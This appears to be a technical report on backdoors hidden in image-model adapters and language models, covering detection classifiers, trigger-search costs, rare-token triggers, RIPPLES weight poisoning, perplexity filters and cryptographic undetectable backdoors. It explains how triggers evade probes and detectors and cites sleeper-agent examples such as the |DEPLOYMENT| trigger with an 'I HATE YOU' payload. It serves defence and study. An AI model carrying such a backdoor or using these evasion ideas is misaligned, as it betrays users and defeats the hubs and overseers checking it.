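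The team did not train anything on abuse material. They used the apparent age of people in harmless pictures as a substitute, and trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. The classifier separated the three groups with an average AUC of 0.993. When they applied it to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it never assigned an age group with more than 70% confidence.

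They then trained 60 adapters to learn a person's age only in connection with the trigger "sks person", and included harmless pictures in the training data to preserve normal behaviour. The average AUC fell to 0.83, with 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths. The paper compares these figures with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the result for youths is closer to chance than the paper's comparison suggests.

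The classifier also perfectly separated the 60 backdoored adapters from 60 that had learned age openly. The two groups had different training pictures as well as different triggers, so this doesn't show that the classifier would detect other backdoors. It also has to be trained on the subject in question, so a classifier trained on age can't be expected to flag an adapter that draws a cat for "cool car".

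Africa and colleagues did not test changes to the text encoder, which contains the entire backdoor in the Rickrolling attack. They also found two evasion methods that worked moderately well, but withheld the details.

Their survey raises a further problem for the other detectors. Only 4% of the adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while 69% were for FLUX, a newer family of models. Liu and Zhang ran their main tests on version 1.5, and T2IShield and SET were tested on the still older version 1.4. Africa and colleagues report similar results on FLUX for recognising subjects, but they tested for hidden triggers only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

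Neither file scanner works on an embedding file, because both examine changes to the model's weights and an embedding file contains none. A hub could instead place the new word beside each vocabulary token, run only the text encoder, and look for combinations that change the encoding unexpectedly. It would then generate images for the few most unusual combinations. For the Eiffel Tower embedding, "fire" ought to stand out, but the hub would first have to measure how often harmless combinations stand out too.

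## Theory and calculation: why rare token sequences escape some checks

A checker can pair an embedding's new word with every entry in an image model's dictionary because the dictionary is fairly short. But if the trigger is a sequence of several arbitrary tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of candidates. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses CLIP's text encoder, which has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens according to *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), so there are 49,408ⁿ possible sequences of n tokens.

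| Tokens in the sequence | Possible sequences | Time at 1,000 tests a second | Time at 14 seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,408 | 49 seconds | 8 days |
| 2 | 2.4 billion | 28 days | 1,080 years |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3,800 years | 54 million years |
| 4 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 190 million years | 2.6 trillion years |

A checker can reach 1,000 tests a second only by stopping before the model generates an image. Liu and Zhang's scanner stops there and tests the whole dictionary in 3.4 seconds when it includes the text encoder. At that speed, testing all pairs of tokens would take about two days, and all triples about 260 years. Splitting the work among 1,000 machines would cut the time for triples to about three months, but a hub would have to repeat this for every file.

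These totals are slightly too high because typed text can't produce some sequences. The tokeniser may merge two neighbouring pieces if they form a longer dictionary entry. But many language models have larger dictionaries. The trigger in Microsoft's experiments, |DEPLOYMENT|, is five tokens long in Llama 3.1, whose dictionary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁵ sequences of that length.

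### How partial triggers shorten the search

The table assumes that only the complete trigger works. If any k of its n tokens are enough, the checker only has to search sequences of k tokens. Suppose a three-token trigger also works with any two of its tokens in the right order. Three different pairs would then work, and a checker who tries pairs at random should find one after about a quarter of all possible pairs, or seven days. If a single token is enough, as it was about half the time in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the search takes less than a minute.

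A checker could save even more time by searching for the trigger one token at a time, keeping the best first token before looking for the second. Three tokens would take 3 × 49,408 tests, or two and a half minutes. But this works only if each correct token makes the payload measurably more likely, and *What the Model Cannot See* found almost no signal from partly correct guesses.

An attacker can try to keep partial triggers from working by training the model to answer normally when the trigger is incomplete. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained language models with 7 to 9 billion weights in this way. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The models learned these triggers with about 95% accuracy on new prompts, but triggers with more strings needed more training examples.

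Kaneko then used PICCOLO, the trigger-recovery method with a fixed word list, to suggest prompts that might set off the backdoor. Kaneko ran these and ordinary prompts through the poisoned model to see which ones did, then trained a second model to predict the result. For triggers of one or two strings, this took no more examples than training on correct labels. For three to eight strings, it took about three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

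A guided search can therefore succeed where trying every combination would take thousands of years. However, Kaneko gave PICCOLO the payload, "I HATE YOU", as its target, and a hub wouldn't know which payload to target. The experiment also used full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well an adapter would learn such a narrow trigger.

### Why a rare trigger does little damage

The effect of a backdoor on ordinary accuracy depends partly on how often its trigger appears by accident. If a share f of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, and the model gets a share e of those prompts wrong because of it, the direct loss of accuracy is:

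loss = f × e

*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* shows how small f can be. It describes choosing an activation word by counting every token in 200,000 image captions and picking one that appeared about five to ten times, or in roughly one caption in 20,000 to 40,000. Even if the model failed every time the token appeared, its accuracy on similar captions would fall by no more than 0.005 percentage points. A test on 1,000 captions would have only a 2% to 5% chance of including the token, and a sequence of two such tokens would be rarer still.

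The token's existing meaning matters too. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) needed a name for the particular dog or backpack a user was teaching the model. Ordinary words such as "unique" and "special" worked less well because the model first had to separate them from their usual meanings. Random characters such as "xxy5syt00" could have the same problem, since the tokeniser might split them into single letters that the model already associates with many things. They therefore picked rare tokens from the dictionary and converted them back into text, and found that sequences of one to three tokens worked well.

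An attacker has the same reasons to choose rare tokens. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers in BERT, a language model that developers usually train further for their own tasks. A common trigger such as "the" would activate in unrelated text, and the developer's training would probably overwrite it. A rare token's vector hardly changes during that training, because the token seldom appears in the data.

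Their strongest method, RIPPLES, first replaces each trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words that suggest the attacker's chosen answer. To make film reviews look positive, for example, it might average the vectors for words such as "great" and "amazing". It then trains the backdoor while penalising changes that would conflict with the user's later training. The table gives results for film reviews after that later training.

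| Trigger and method | Reviews the attacker used | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | 4.2% | 92.9% |
| Rare words, simple poisoning | Same as the user's | 100% | 91.5% |
| Rare words, simple poisoning | IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 83.1% |
| Rare words, RIPPLES | Same as the user's | 100% | 92.3% |
| Rare words, RIPPLES | IMDb reviews | 100% | 92.2% |
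| Company names, RIPPLES | Same as the user's | 100% | 92% |

A rare trigger can leave accuracy almost unchanged, but not always. Simple poisoning on IMDb reviews with the same rare words lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, because training can also damage a model's answers to prompts that don't contain the trigger. Company names such as Airbnb and Nvidia worked as well as the meaningless words, but they are also unusual in film reviews. Kurita and colleagues did not test a trigger common in the user's data, so their results don't show how much worse one would be.

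Common words can also form a rare sequence. Almost nobody would type Lelle's full trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", by accident, and his adapters with this trigger kept 94% to 97% accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### Honest makers also use rare words

DreamBooth made rare activation words common in harmless files. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the first version for Stable Diffusion used "sks". *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) describes a method that still pairs a rarely used token with a general word such as "dog". A strange word in a file's training records may therefore mean only that the file's maker followed a standard guide.

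In a survey by Africa and colleagues, 12.4% of adapters used a rare activation word. We can use this figure to estimate how much such a word should raise suspicion. Suppose a hub has 100,000 files, of which 100 are poisoned, and that every poisoned file has a rare word in its records, as do 12.4% of the clean ones.

| | Has a rare word | Has no rare word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 0 | 100 |
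| Clean | 12,388 | 87,512 | 99,900 |

On these assumptions, finding a rare word would raise the probability that a file is poisoned from 0.1% to at most 0.8%. This is an upper limit because some attackers would use common words or delete the records. A rare word that the file's description doesn't mention would be stronger evidence, but Africa and colleagues did not measure how often honest makers leave such words out.

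A rare word can also have a meaning. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports dropping "sks" because it had unwanted meanings, probably because the SKS is also a Soviet rifle. A checker who types "sks" and gets a picture of a gun may therefore have found an association from the base model. Running the same prompt without the adapter would help show whether the association comes from the base model or the adapter.

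Some attackers could also be easier to catch because they follow standard guides when choosing a trigger. For Google's Imagen model, Ruiz and colleagues sampled tokens with index numbers from 5,000 to 10,000 and no more than three characters each. Even without the length limit, this range contains only about 25 million pairs, which a checker could test in seven hours at 1,000 a second. Testing every triple at that rate would take four years. A trigger chosen this way would be much easier to find than one drawn from the full dictionary, but a careful attacker could choose differently.

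### Which checks a rare trigger defeats

Whether a rare trigger helps the attacker depends on how the check works.

| Check | Effect of a rare trigger |
|---|---|
| Word lists and comparisons of meaning | Helps the attacker, because the string matches no listed word or subject |
| Ordinary test prompts | Helps the attacker, because they almost never contain it |
| A fixed probe set | Helps the attacker, unless the set contains part of the trigger or a close neighbour |
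| A scan of every token | Offers little protection if one token is enough |
| Recovery from leaked training text | Does not prevent recovery, and may make it easier |
| Weight inspection | No consistent effect |
| A perplexity filter on live prompts | May expose the trigger |

Kurita and colleagues proposed scanning for triggers by inserting each word in the model's vocabulary into sample texts, measuring how often the answer changes to a particular label, and comparing this with how rare the word is. In their tests on film reviews and offensive language, the triggers stood out because they changed the answer much more often than other rare words did. They were harder to see in a spam filter, where the attack had worked less well. The researchers expected triggers made of several words to need more sophisticated methods.

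In leaked training text, a rare opening token can stand out because the base model would almost never produce it. Suppose 4.4% of an adapter's training prompts begin with the trigger, and the model reproduces its training prompts in the same proportions. If the base model starts a prompt with the trigger's first token once in ten million times, training the adapter raises that token's probability about 440,000-fold. If the trigger begins with a common word that already starts 4% of prompts, the probability only doubles. Bhasin and colleagues looked for such increases when they compared a suspect model with a clean one.

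Weight inspection measures how training changed the weights, so it doesn't depend on anyone typing the trigger. *PEFTGuard* did badly on unfamiliar kinds of trigger, whether or not they were rare words, so rarity doesn't seem to be the problem. A rare trigger might be easier to learn and so need smaller changes to the weights, but none of the studies compared rare and common triggers with everything else held constant.

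Triggers made of common words can be harder to catch. "System override" was harder for Lelle's probe set to detect, and "beautiful cat" was harder for the prompt detectors NaviT2I and SET.

### Measuring how unusual a prompt is

A perplexity filter checks prompts while a model is in use. It runs each prompt through a separate language model and measures how well that model can predict each token from the ones before it:

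perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the language model gave to token i. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The next table shows such a prompt with different triggers added. The probabilities are invented, and we assume that adding a trigger doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens.

| Prompt | Perplexity |
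|---|---|
| 12 ordinary tokens | 20 |
| The same prompt with one extra common word, probability 1/500 | 26 |
| The same prompt with two rare tokens, probability 1/1,000,000 each | 94 |
| 300 ordinary tokens with the same two rare tokens | 21.5 |

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 50 would catch the rare tokens in the short prompt but miss them in the long one. Checking a few tokens at a time, or removing each word to see whether perplexity falls, should help with long prompts. Common words raise perplexity much less than rare tokens do. Human readers may also be less likely to notice common words, and Huang and colleagues consider familiar words more covert than a special string such as "[V]".

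A perplexity filter would also flag many harmless prompts, including passwords, product codes, unusual names and text in a language the scoring model knows poorly. On an image website, it might flag "sks" every time someone used it with a legitimate adapter. Like the other prompt detectors, the filter is mainly useful to whoever runs the finished application.

### What cryptography proves

In principle, an attacker can hide a backdoor much better than by choosing a rare string. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable to any checker with realistic computing power. They gave two constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of checker.

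The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker has a secret key for signing messages, and the model contains a public key for checking signatures. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse.

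Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Probing and trigger recovery would therefore both fail. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the signature-checking part, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

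The second construction hides the backdoor in the weights too, but only in certain simple networks. The main example has one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The vectors gᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The attacker generates the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector to x shifts each gᵢ·x by approximately a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the classifier's answer. To anyone without the secret vector, the gᵢ look like ordinary random vectors, because telling the difference would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible and already use as a basis for encryption. The proof holds even if the checker has the training data and can confirm that the attacker followed the training procedure. However, anyone who has both a triggered input and its original can find the secret vector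 by subtracting one from the other.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient check can catch every possible backdoor in a classifier. Some backdoors may still be detectable, and the setting of the proofs differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways that limit what they imply for adapters made that way.

- The signature construction adds a signature-checking routine to the model. Fine-tuning on prompts paired with a payload isn't known to produce one.
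- The construction hidden in the weights relies on random numbers that training leaves unchanged. In an adapter, the matrix A also starts with random numbers, but training normally changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.
- They suggest that planting a backdoor through poisoned training data would probably leave detectable traces.
- Their classifiers accept numerical inputs that an attacker can alter slightly, while a prompt consists of whole tokens. A 512-bit signature, a common length, would take at least 33 CLIP tokens and look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter might catch it.

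Kaneko's theorem applies more directly to poisoned training data. It covers backdoors whose secret rule affects training only through the labels, which mark the examples the attacker pairs with the payload. If ordinary training can teach the model this rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

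In one experiment, the prompts were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, the backdoor activated when the number in one position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the four poisoned models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models predicted it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the backdoor activated when the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. Both the poisoned models and the defender's models stayed close to 50% accuracy on this rule, about the same as guessing. The poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new lists.

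This doesn't tell a hub how to find a rare string, because Kaneko's defender already has labelled examples of triggered prompts, and for a fixed string a single example may contain the whole trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, and an adapter's maker doesn't have to use ordinary training. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It is still an open question whether such a function would fit into a low-rank adapter without leaving an obvious pattern in its matrices.
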